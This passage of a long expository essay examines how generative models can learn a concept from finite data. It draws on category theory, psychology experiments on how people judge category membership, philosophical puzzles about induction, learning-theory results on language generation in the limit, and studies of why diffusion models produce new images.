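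The thesis also describes an experiment, not included in the paper, in which Gavranović acted as the observer before training. It used StyleGAN, an existing generator that turns 512 numbers into a realistic 1024-by-1024-pixel image of a face. A script displayed random StyleGAN faces, and Gavranović sorted them by eye into 356 with glasses and 1,576 without. The networks c and d then learned to transform the lists of 512 numbers behind these faces, while StyleGAN generated the images.

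The outputs looked realistic from the start, so an observer who asked only "is this a face?" would have approved nearly all of them. But some versions of the networks preserved the person's features and others added and removed glasses, and none did both. Gavranović suggests that the equations may need extra constraints, that the lists of numbers may not have the same structure as the pictures, or that the right settings were never found.

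### Problems with the definition

Gavranović admits that a concept may have edge cases, or be ambiguous or even inconsistent, but sets the problem aside by assuming that every dataset belongs to a single, well-defined and unambiguous concept, on the grounds that many datasets do. But even when every picture in a dataset is clearly a horse, the space around the dataset can be full of unclear cases, and the observer has to judge every point in that space. Because a set either contains a picture or does not, the definition doesn't allow the answer "I'm not sure", which Carnap's linguist recorded as a result in its own right.

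The equations cause a more serious problem. If F and G undo each other exactly, they match horse pictures and zebra pictures one to one. This requires exactly as many zebra pictures as horse pictures of a given size, which there is no reason to expect. If two pictures differ only in whether the horse is brown or black, most people would accept the same zebra for both. But if G gives both horses the same zebra, F can return only one of them, and the equation fails for the other. To satisfy the equations, G has to store the horse's coat colour somewhere in the zebra picture. *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks* (Fan, Laakkonen et al., 2024) notes that CycleGANs may hide data imperceptibly when one side has more variety than the other. So a transformation can look right to an observer and still violate the schema, or satisfy it by means the observer can't see.

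The list of 100 numbers in the glasses experiment is a partial remedy because it specifies which glasses to add, which a bare face does not determine. Augmented CycleGAN, which Amjad Almahairi and colleagues introduced in 2018, similarly adds an extra variable to each side so that one picture can have many counterparts.

Information is also lost in the other direction, when dark glasses cover the eyes. Suppose two photographs of a bare face differ only in eye colour, blue in one and brown in the other. Once c adds the same opaque glasses to both, the two pictures should be identical, so d cannot recover both eye colours. The 100 numbers don't help, because they belong to the side without glasses, and the information is missing from the picture with them. Gavranović concedes that this invalidates the one-to-one match, and assumes for the paper that the networks can fill in the covered part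 of the face unambiguously. A network that always filled in brown eyes might well satisfy an observer who had never met the person, even though the equation would fail for everyone with blue eyes.

The networks could not have satisfied the equations on the whole embedding space. A 32 by 32 colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and adding a list of 100 more makes 3,172. Neural networks are usually continuous functions, and no continuous function can map a 3,172-dimensional space into a 3,072-dimensional one without giving some different inputs the same output. The equations can therefore hold only on a smaller part of the space, such as the concept, and only the observer can determine where that part ends.

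### What later work kept and changed

Later categorical work still trained networks to satisfy equations between paths. Much of it changed the equations, or used labels to make them easier to check.

Fan and colleagues replaced the two-way match with rules for editing one attribute of a picture. One network, "get", reads the attribute, and another, "put", changes it. If the attribute is the colour of a shape, the rules are:

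- "get" returns the correct colour for labelled pictures.
- If "put" makes a shape blue, "get" then returns blue.
- If "put" gives a red shape the colour red, the picture stays the same.
- If "put" makes a red shape blue and then red again, the original picture comes back.

A stricter version adds, among other things, a rule that a second edit completely overrides the first. This excludes some solutions that CycleGAN's equations allow, such as flipping every picture left to right. In experiments with the basic rules, "put" changed handwritten digits into other digits while keeping their slant and stroke weight.

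The last of the basic rules still fails when an edit destroys information. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial attribute, "blue-circleness", which measures how much a shape resembles a blue circle. More kinds of shape score 0 than score 0.4, so raising the score from 0 to 0.4 must turn some different kinds into the same one. To fix this, they give "put" a scratchpad, an extra output that it can read at the next edit. For dark glasses, the scratchpad could hold the eye colour. This makes the rule hold without hiding anything in the picture, but an observer who sees only pictures cannot check the scratchpad's contents.

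Chytas, Lokhande and Singh (2024), in *Pooling Image Datasets with Multiple Covariate Shift and Imbalance*, applied the equations to the networks' internal vectors instead of to the pictures. Using labels for how two pictures differ, they trained a matrix to turn one picture's vector into the other's. In a small demonstration, the matrix represented "add one" for pictures of handwritten digits. Because this kind of matrix always has an inverse, the system could also subtract, although it was never trained on subtraction. Given a picture of a 6 and the task "6 − 4", it applied the inverse four times and drew a 2.

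Chytas and colleagues mainly applied their method to brain scans from different hospitals, where differences between scanners can obscure signs of disease. They measured how much the internal vectors still differed between scanners, rather than inspecting pictures. The difference was more than 80 per cent smaller than with the best earlier method, and the model distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people as accurately as an uncorrected one. These measurements cover whole test sets, which Gavranović's inspection could not do. But they depend on labels for properties such as scanner, age and diagnosis, and no such label exists for whether a zebra is the right one.

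In *DiagrammaticLearning*, Lary, Wilentz and colleagues (2025) turned the general recipe into software. A user draws a graph of spaces and maps, and the program compiles it into one loss that pushes parallel paths towards agreement. Gavranović had tried only the GAN and CycleGAN schemas, while Lary and colleagues used their software for tasks such as captioning photographs and training a small network to imitate a larger one. In these tasks, one of the parallel paths often leads directly to a stored label, so a program can check whether the paths agree on the training data by looking up that label.

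The product task exposed another limit of a schema with equations, which can express that two dots match one to one but not that one of them is a product. Gavranović had to put that meaning into the dataset. The paper's footnotes point to *sketches*, a richer kind of schema that can express such facts. Mahadevan (2026), in *Learning in Infinitesimal Non-Compositional Sketches*, bases a theory of learning on them. To succeed, a functor on the graph must still give one on the schema with equations, but it must now also satisfy the sketch's other constraints, such as one set being the product of two others. Mahadevan adds a test of whether the constraints still hold under very small changes, and leaves the experiments to companion papers.

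A richer schema can express more of what the designer intends, but it doesn't determine which pictures show horses. Fan and colleagues do not expect any general method for translating descriptions in ordinary language into equations. Gavranović's definition relies on the claim that "we can easily tell if an image contains a given concept", but the experiments with glasses did not test how often people agree on whether an image contains the concept.

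## How reliably people judge membership

Gavranović's definition requires an observer who can classify any point in the embedding space. Psychologists have measured how well people classify things, but mostly using words and ordinary photographs rather than generated outputs.

### Clear cases

In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) asked people to decide whether photographs they had never seen before contained an animal. Each photograph was shown for 20 milliseconds, and about 94 per cent of the answers were correct. Response times include the time taken to move a hand, so the researchers also recorded electrical signals from the scalp. The signals for photographs with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, so the visual part of the task takes less time than that.

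When pictures are sharper and there is no time pressure, people make so few mistakes that they are hard to study. Partly for this reason, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) used a collection of tiny, blurry images to measure human uncertainty.

This is good evidence that Gavranović's premise holds for ordinary photographs, but they include few of the in-between cases that half-trained generators produce.

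### Borderline cases

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, such as "apple" to "fruit", and asked them again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about borderline items, such as bookends, and changed up to 22 per cent of their answers about such items between sessions, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

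Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 items from the lists and found 324 that were accepted as category members in between 5 and 95 per cent of answers. Because the researchers chose the lists, this two-thirds share does not estimate how often people meet borderline cases in life. The more useful finding is that ratings of how typical each item was, from a separate group of students, predicted about 86 per cent of the variation in how often people accepted it.

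Some of the exceptions involved appearance. Fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than their typicality ratings predicted, presumably because people give less weight to looks when deciding membership than when rating typicality. But they still give looks a lot of weight. In an earlier experiment that Hampton describes, people read about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra.

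Gavranović's definition forces the observer to answer yes or no. Allowing a third answer, so that people could set doubtful items aside, made practically no difference to consistency in *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012). In that study, 62 students classified 132 items in six categories and did so again two weeks later. One group could answer only yes or no, and gave the same answer both times in 83.2 per cent of cases. The other group could also answer "maybe", and was told to say yes or no only when confident. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers measured how consistently the second group separated "definitely yes" from the other two answers, did the same for "definitely no", and averaged the two results to get 83.6 per cent.

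In another experiment, with 32 students, the same option raised consistency on general knowledge from 82 to 90 per cent but did not change consistency on categories. Students who said they were unsure of a fact said so again a week later about 80 per cent of the time, but for categories they did so only about half the time. The boundary between "clearly a horse" and "perhaps a horse" is apparently as unsteady as the one between "horse" and "not a horse", so an observer choosing among three answers has to draw two unsteady boundaries instead of one.

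Some disagreement is between people who each answer consistently. Students in the yes-or-no group answered that chess is not a sport 58 per cent of the time. If every student had answered at random with those odds both times, they would have repeated themselves in 0.58² + 0.42², or 51 per cent, of cases. They actually did so in 83 per cent. Unless many remembered their first answers, most students had a fairly stable view of chess, but their views differed.

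### Differences between people

In *Concepts and Natural Language*, Hampton prefers the explanation that people disagree about membership because the judgement itself involves chance, rather than because they hold different beliefs, lack knowledge or imagine different contexts. On this view, people compare an item with a prototype, and the features that come to mind, and their weights, vary from one occasion to the next. In an experiment by Hampton, Danièle Dubois and Wenchi Yeh, some people classified items for imaginary tax regulations, others for a search engine, and others with no stated purpose. Surprisingly, giving people a context did not reduce disagreement or inconsistency overall.

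With Steven Verheyen and Gert Storms, Hampton turned this view into a formula for the probability that person p accepts item i:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{\alpha(\beta_i - \theta_p)}}{1 + e^{\alpha(\beta_i - \theta_p)}}$$

Here β measures how similar the item is to the prototype, θ is the person's threshold, and α determines how sharp the category's boundary is. For example, if α is 1 and a picture of a mule has a β of 1 for "horse", someone with a threshold of 0 would accept the mule 73 per cent of the time, and someone with a threshold of 2 would accept it 27 per cent of the time. The model fitted about 48,000 judgements by 250 people well. It also showed that people who were generous with one category tended weakly to be generous with others.

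A single threshold per person cannot describe people who care about different features. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for such differences by assigning each of 1,799 people one animal or one American politician. A person assigned "finch" answered questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person answered 36 such questions twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that allows for this inconsistency and favours a small number of groups. This still produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent, depending on the animal.

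These groups disagree about what finches are like but may still agree on which birds are finches. Nobody in the study had to say whether a particular bird was a finch, so the results are only indirect evidence about membership. Marti and colleagues also asked people to guess how many others out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. The guesses averaged about two thirds over most of the range of actual agreement, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. If a researcher inspects outputs alone, as Gavranović did, their confidence that everyone would see a picture the same way is therefore poor evidence that others would.

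Judgments of membership also depend on language. Hampton describes a study in which Barbara Malt and colleagues showed photographs of 60 containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups largely agreed on which containers were similar, with correlations above 0.90, but agreed less when naming them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.55. A generator of "bottles" could therefore satisfy English speakers and still produce pictures that fall outside the nearest Spanish category.

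### Graded labels for photographs

Peterson and colleagues ran the most extensive of these studies that used photographs. They took the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, including horses and deer. They had 2,571 people each classify 200 images by clicking one of the ten labels, which produced 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR10H, gives the share of people who chose each label for each image, instead of a single correct label.

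Training can use these shares directly. Write p_human(c) for the share of people who chose class c and p_model(c) for the probability that a network gives it. The loss for one image is

$$-\sum_{c} p_{\text{human}}(c)\,\log p_{\text{model}}(c)$$

Suppose that 44 out of 50 people label an image "horse" and the other six label it "deer". A network that returns 0.88 for horse and 0.12 for deer has a loss of 0.37, while a more confident network that returns 0.99 and 0.01 has a higher loss of 0.56. If the label is simply "horse", the losses are 0.13 and 0.01, so training rewards more confidence than the observers' labels support.

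Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network with and without graded labels. On other CIFAR-10 images, the graded labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent. On a set of less similar images, in which zebras counted as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent. These gains are small, but the loss fell much more, by 29 and 38 per cent respectively. People's disagreements evidently contain information about which images resemble each other, and are not just careless clicks. Networks with ordinary training did not reproduce the human pattern of uncertainty, which is a reason not to let a classifier replace people on borderline images.

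A share of 0.88 for "horse" probably means that the picture showed an ordinary horse or an ordinary deer and was too small for everyone to tell which. It does not mean that the animal was 88 per cent horse. People also had to choose one of ten labels and could not answer "none of these". The share therefore reflects both blurred images and vague concepts, and a designer who wants to know how vague "horse" is would need sharp pictures of doubtful cases.

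### Seeing things that are not there

Observers can also agree on an answer that the designer would consider wrong. A well-known example is pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in objects such as electrical sockets and clouds. Expectation strengthens it. In 2014, Jiangang Liu and colleagues told people that half of a series of images contained faces, then showed them only visual noise. The participants reported faces in about a third of the images. An observer who knows that a generator is supposed to make faces is in a similar position, especially when its outputs are blurry.

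Slight changes to an image that mislead classifiers can also influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) adapted many different vision models to imitate the first stages of human vision, then designed changes that fooled them. The changes also influenced the answers of people who saw the images only briefly.

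Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in 2023. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph contained nothing like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had moved by more than 2 levels out of 256. The effect appeared because people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and they would presumably have answered a simple "is this a cat?" correctly. The effect therefore matters more for methods that rely on choices between similar images.

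### Drawing a concept out of people

One method of this kind recovers a concept from people's choices alone, without a dataset. Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and Richard Shiffrin gave a full account of it in 2010 under the name *Markov chain Monte Carlo with people*. A Markov chain is a series in which each item depends only on the one before. Statisticians use such chains to sample from distributions that are hard to sample directly, with a formula that decides at each step whether to move to a new item. Here a person makes that decision:

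1. A program displays the current picture and a new one, which it has made by changing the current one at random.
2. The person picks the better example of a horse.
3. The chosen picture becomes the current picture, and the program proposes another.

The method assumes that every picture x has some strength s(x) as an example of a horse, and that people choose between two pictures in proportion to their strengths, so they prefer a new picture y to x with probability s(y) / (s(x) + s(y)).

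Suppose there are only three pictures: a horse from the side with strength 6, a horse's head with strength 3, and a donkey with strength 1. Each round, the program proposes one of the two other pictures, with equal chances. If the chain starts at the donkey and the program proposes the side view, the person switches with probability 6/7. If it proposes the head, the probability is 3/4. Halving these gives the chances after one round:

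| Judgements so far | Side view | Head | Donkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 43% | 38% | 20% |
| 2 | 54% | 35% | 12% |
| 3 | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| Long run | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The long-run figures are the strengths as shares of their total, so the chain has recovered numbers that the person could not have stated. To see why it settles there, suppose the chain is already at each picture in proportion to its strength. The rate of moves from x to y is then proportional to

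$$s(x)\cdot\frac{s(y)}{s(x)+s(y)}$$

Swapping x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the shares stay constant. A researcher discards the early rounds, which depend on the starting picture, and treats the rest as samples from the person's concept.

Sanborn and colleagues tried the method on stick figures of four-legged animals. Nine numbers, such as leg length and neck length, determined each figure, and people chose which of two figures was the better giraffe, horse, cat or dog. The chains produced recognisable animals of each kind, although the researchers had given the program no examples.

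The assumption about how people choose may be wrong. If people always pick the stronger picture, the chain in the example moves to the side view at the first opportunity and stays there. The researcher would then conclude that a horse's head does not belong to the concept.

A deeper problem is that "which is the better horse?" is a question about typicality, not membership. In Hampton's (2007) *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are birds to the full degree of 1. As similarity to the prototype grows, membership rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, while typicality keeps rising. In the three-picture example, the head turns up half as often as the side view, although both clearly show horses, and the donkey turns up 10 per cent of the time, although it isn't a horse. Someone still has to choose a cut-off to turn these frequencies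 into a set of horse pictures.

Nine numbers describe a stick figure, but a small colour photograph takes thousands, and random changes to its pixels only add static. In 2018, Joshua Peterson, Griffiths and others ran the chain on the numbers that a trained image generator takes as input, so that every proposal was a fairly natural picture. This makes the method practical for images, but the chain can reach only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce foals, researchers will not learn that people count foals as horses, however many judgements they collect.

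Each two-way choice also yields little information. In 2020, Peter Harrison and colleagues replaced these choices with a slider and called the method *Gibbs sampling with people*. The slider changes one number at a time, such as leg length, and a person moves it until the picture is the best example of a horse. In the next round, often with another person, the next number is adjusted in the same way. In a comparison using colours, the slider method clearly did better than two-way choices. The researchers also used it to explore StyleGAN, the face generator from Gavranović's unpublished glasses experiment. They could combine several people's slider positions before moving on, which makes the chain less noisy but steers it towards a single best example and away from the concept's variety.

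### When observers disagree

If many people contribute to a chain, its samples come from a blend of their concepts. A designer who wants to claim that a generator has learned "the" concept has the same problem when observers disagree about what that concept is.

The simplest solution is a majority vote. This restores a set with a sharp boundary, as Gavranović's definition requires, and reduces the effect of individuals' inconsistent answers. If people differ only in their thresholds, the majority's concept is that of the person with the median threshold. Otherwise, it may match no one's concept. Suppose Ann counts a bronze statue and a cartoon as horse pictures but rejects a close-up of a nostril. Ben accepts only the cartoon and the close-up, and Cleo only the statue and the close-up. Each picture gets two votes out of three, so a generator that produces all three would be valid by majority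 vote, although each person would reject one of its pictures.

Some people's votes could also count for more than others'. Hampton describes experiments by Nick Braisby in which people were told whether biologists or other shoppers still considered a food such as genetically modified salmon to be salmon. They agreed with the biologists about 75 per cent of the time and with the shoppers about 60 per cent, where 50 per cent would have meant no influence. A designer might reasonably give vets more votes on whether a mule is a horse, but would again have to choose suitable observers without first deciding what counts as a horse.

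A graded concept records disagreement by giving each picture a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of people who accept it. Validity must then be stated with a number too. The designer can claim that at least 95 per cent of observers would accept each output as a horse, rather than that all outputs are horses. Coverage becomes harder to state, because it is unclear whether a good generator should produce pictures that only half the observers accept, and if so how often. The numbers are also less exact than they look, since a different group of people or a larger screen could change them.

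The remaining option is to specify a separate concept for each observer. This is closest to Carnap's account, in which the linguist studied only what Karl meant. A generator may then have learned Ann's concept but not Ben's, without either person being mistaken. This option describes settled differences, such as those over chess, most accurately, but it needs far more judgements. Even in the study by Peterson and colleagues, which collected half a million answers, each person saw only 2 per cent of the images.

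The threshold model is a compromise that uses everyone's judgements to place the pictures on one scale, and then needs only enough answers from each person to estimate that person's threshold. A designer could report that a generator's outputs lie above the thresholds of nine observers out of ten. But the model works only if everyone ranks the pictures in the same order, and Ann, Ben and Cleo rank them differently.

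## Why a finite dataset leaves the concept open

Even if observers agreed about every picture, a dataset would contain only some of the pictures they accept, so many different concepts would fit it. For example, there are 2^4 = 16 black-and-white images of 2 by 2 pixels. If three of them form the dataset, a concept that fits must include those three, but it can include or exclude each of the other 13. That leaves 2^13 = 8,192 concepts.

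The three examples also don't make any of the other 13 images more likely to belong to the concept, because each belongs to 4,096 of the 8,192 concepts. A fourth example halves the number of concepts, but each of the 12 remaining images still belongs to half of those left. Even with 15 examples, two concepts remain, and only one of them includes the last image.

Most of these concepts are arbitrary sets that nobody would have in mind, but Gavranović gives an example with two sensible candidates. A dataset of male faces could represent the concept "male face", or it could be a poor sample of faces in general. An observer can easily sort pictures by either concept once they know which one to apply, but the dataset doesn't determine that because its photographs fit both.

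### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman turned this kind of gap into an argument about all predictions from experience in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Choose a date in the future. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. The argument runs:

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All those examinations took place before the date, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
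3. If instances alone support a generalisation, the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".
4. The two generalisations conflict about emeralds that nobody examines until after the date.
5. So the instances alone give no reason to expect those emeralds to be green.

The premise to attack is 3. Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. If "bleen" is "grue" with the colours swapped, someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's own solution was to favour "green" because it has a much longer record of use in predictions.

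The same argument applies to pictures. A picture is a "hozebra" if it is in CycleGAN's horse dataset and shows a horse, or is outside the dataset and shows a zebra. All 939 horse photographs are hozebras, so by that standard a generator that produced only new zebras would continue the dataset correctly.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a doubt about what people mean. Define "x quus y" as x + y if both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. Now suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant quus, and should have answered 5:

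1. All the person's past answers fit both plus and quus.
2. Any rule they learned, such as "count the two piles together", consists of words they have also used only finitely often, so "count" can have a deviant reading too.
3. Their dispositions don't settle the matter, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.
4. So no fact about the person makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that accords with what they meant.

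Premise 3 is a problem for Carnap's proposal that an intension is a disposition. If Karl is disposed to call a distant mule a "Pferd", his disposition covers some mules, and we can't dismiss these as errors without first knowing what he means. If we count only his dispositions in good conditions, we again face the difficulty of choosing those conditions. If the sceptic is right, asking the designers of a horse generator what they meant by "horse" would only add more finite evidence.

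A common reply to both arguments is that some concepts are more natural than others. W. V. Quine argued that green things resemble one another more than grue things do, and that natural selection has given people a sense of similarity that tends to yield good predictions. David Lewis argued that words refer to the more natural of the candidates that fit their use, which favours plus over quus. The counterpart in machine learning is *inductive bias*, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) use in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* to mean any assumptions a learning algorithm uses to get from its dataset to a distribution.

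This reply works for hozebras but not for the male faces, since "face" and "male face" both seem natural. It also doesn't guarantee that a network's bias favours the concepts that people find natural.

### Identifying a concept from examples

In 1967, Mark Gold studied whether a learner that starts with a list of candidate concepts and sees unlimited examples can settle on the right one. Each candidate is a "language", which here can be any infinite set of items. An opponent secretly chooses one and shows its items one at a time, in any order, as long as every item eventually appears. After each item, the learner guesses a language. It never sees non-members, and nobody tells it whether a guess was right. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if all its guesses are right from some point on.

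Suppose there is one candidate language for each integer n, containing all integers from n up. The learner can always guess that the language starts at the smallest number shown so far. This guess changes only finitely many times, and the final guess is correct.

If we add just one more candidate, "all integers", no learner can succeed on the whole list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give the argument for a larger family:

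1. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must at some point guess "0 and up", or it would fail if that were the language.
2. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up".
3. The opponent does the same with −2, −3 and so on.

Every integer eventually appears, so the language is "all integers", but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

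Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists avoid this problem. Roughly, each language needs a finite "tell-tale" set of its own items that no smaller language on the list fully contains. "All integers" has no such set, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member m, and "m and up" contains the whole set. Random examples do not help. Angluin later proved that if a list cannot be identified in the limit, it still cannot be when the examples are random draws, and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) strengthened that proof in *On the Limits of Language Generation*.

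Images of a fixed size are finite in number, so these impossibility proofs don't apply to them directly. A learner can identify any language from a finite list in the limit, but this can take a very long time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of two candidates, "all strings" and "strings of even length". A learner can guess "even length" until an odd-length string appears, but no fixed number of even-length strings guarantees that the guess is right. Likewise, a learner can guess "male faces" until a woman appears, but however many men it has seen, the next picture could be of a woman, unless it has seen every possible picture of a man.

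### Producing new items without identifying the concept

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task. After each example, the learner has to output an item that the opponent has not shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the opponent's language. With the integers this is easy even if "all integers" is on the list, because the learner can output one more than the largest number shown so far, which belongs to every candidate that fits the examples.

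They proved that this is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning every list whose entries one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t, the learner does the following:

1. It takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack an item the opponent has shown.
2. It calls a remaining language *critical* if it lies inside every remaining language that comes before it. The critical languages are therefore nested, each inside the one before.
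3. It outputs a new item from the last critical language.

Only finitely many languages come before the opponent's language, K, on the list, and the examples eventually rule out every one that does not contain all of K. From then on K is critical, so the last critical language is either K or a subset of K. Every output is therefore valid, although the learner never finds out that it has reached this point.

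The drawback is that the last critical language may cover less and less of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the task to guessing a hidden convex shape from a few of its points. The points don't determine exactly where the shape's edge is, but every point between them must be inside it. An even simpler program could keep producing new horse pictures by making tiny changes to the pixels of one stored photograph, without having learned anything about horses.

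### How much of the concept a generator can cover

Researchers in this field use "breadth" for what is here called coverage, and they have defined it in several ways:

| Requirement | What the generator may get wrong | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact breadth | Nothing: it must be able to output every unseen item of K and nothing else | Only if identification is possible |
| Approximate breadth | It may miss finitely many items | Under a weaker version of Angluin's condition |
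| Exhaustive generation | It may output finitely many wrong items, and past examples and outputs count as covered | Under a weaker version of Angluin's condition |
| Lower density of ½ | It may miss about half of K, counted along a fixed order | For every countable list |

Kalavasis and colleagues first proved the result on exact breadth for generators where a program can decide whether the generator could ever output a given item, which includes models that write one token at a time. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) dropped that assumption and proved that no algorithm can exhaustively generate from the list of integer languages above. The opponent again chooses examples that, at infinitely many steps, also fit some "−n and up", so the generator can output only finitely many numbers below −n. But if the language is "all integers", the generator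 must cover infinitely many of them. The first team's follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), then proved for all generators that exact breadth is possible if and only if identification is.

Allowing even one mistake can make a large difference. Charikar and Pabbaraju consider a list of languages containing "all integers" and, for each integer n, "all integers except n". No learner can identify the language, because no finite set of examples shows that nothing is missing. But an algorithm that ignores the examples and outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on covers every language on the list and makes at most one mistake.

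Later work measures how much of K a generator covers. If O is the set of everything the generator ever outputs, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives its lower density in K as

$$\mu_{\text{low}}(O,K) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{number of the first } n \text{ items of } K \text{ that are in } O}{n}$$

For example, the even numbers have a lower density of ½ in the positive integers. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei first guaranteed a density of 1/8 for every countable list, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). They later raised this to ½, which *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes as the best possible constant. The limit makes sense because outputs must be new, and the opponent can always show the earliest item neither side has used.

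A generator with a density of ½ may still leave large gaps. A horse generator could reach that density without ever producing a foal, if foals make up less than half of the pictures along the chosen order. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* proves that, under a local measure of breadth, there are lists for which every eventually valid generator leaves arbitrarily large sparse regions. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for one collection of languages, if a generator guarantees density x on one language and y on all the others, then x + y is at most ½.

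These theorems show that valid outputs are weak evidence of coverage, since a learner can produce them forever on lists where full coverage is impossible. The theorems assume infinite languages and an opponent who picks the worst possible order, so they don't prove that any particular image generator must fail.

### How trained generators fill the gap

Real generators produce new images according to their architecture and training, not by working through a list of candidates. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training GANs and variational autoencoders (which learn to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them) on datasets whose contents they controlled. In one experiment, every training image contained exactly six coloured dots, but the trained model produced images with four to nine. Many of these images were invalid if the concept was "six dots", but all were valid if it was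 "some dots".

Another dataset consisted of discs that were either 30 or 40 per cent red. The models most often generated discs that were about 35 per cent red, a proportion that never appeared in training. When the training proportions were 30 and 90 per cent, the models generated two separate groups of discs.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how many combinations of features, such as size, position and colour, appeared in training. Models trained on 10 to 20 combinations reproduced those almost exactly, while models trained on about 100 also generated many new ones. Neither a larger network nor twice as many training images changed this pattern. The researchers warn that new combinations are not always desirable, and give the example that swans are not black. But Australia has black swans, so a model trained only on white swans would be right to generate a black one if the concept was "swan",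 which we could not determine from the dataset alone.

A feature can also be more or less common in generated images than in the dataset. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) found such shifts on photographs of celebrities and of clothing. The shifts were larger for small diffusion models and a GAN called BigGAN than for large diffusion models, even though the models scored similarly on standard measures of image quality.

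In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues give evidence that a network's bias fills in what a finite dataset leaves open. They trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of CelebA faces, then generated images from both models, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the models produced near-copies of their own training images. With 100,000 each, they produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble photographs in either set.

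The two large datasets therefore led to almost the same distribution, out of a vast number that would have fitted either one. But both models had the same architecture and both datasets came from the same collection, CelebA, so the models could easily share a mistake. If CelebA lacks some kind of face, two models trained on it can agree perfectly and both leave it out. Kadkhodaie and colleagues note that realistic outputs do not guarantee that a model's bias fits the true distribution.

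In a further test, they rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way. The rearranged pictures contain the same information, since anyone who knows the rule can undo it, but the network did substantially worse on them. The network is biased towards wave-like patterns that follow an image's outlines and fill its smooth areas, and scrambling destroys these patterns. This bias may be specific to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. According to *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025), diffusion models built on transformers do not seem to have it.

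### Where the new images come from

A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would produce nothing new. Its task is to estimate the clean image behind a noisy one, y. If the training images x₁, x₂ and so on are the only possible answers and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat{x}(y) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

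Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, with brightness 0 and 1, and the noisy pixel has brightness 0.6. The estimate is about 0.60 when σ is 0.5 and about 0.99995 when σ is 0.1. As the model removes noise, the nearest training image gains almost all the weight, so the process ends at a copy of that image.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute novelty to two limits that keep a convolutional network from this perfect solution. At each step, the network adjusts each pixel using only a small window around it, and it applies the same rule wherever the window is. Different parts of the picture can therefore come to match patches from different training images, forming a mosaic.

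Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of 3 by 3 pixels. The theory allows any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. Vertical stripes two pixels wide qualify, because a black pixel's window contains six black pixels and three white ones. Stripes one pixel wide do not, because a black pixel's window then contains only three black pixels. A designer who meant "pictures of a single colour" would reject the wider stripes, while one who meant "black and white patterns" would accept them.

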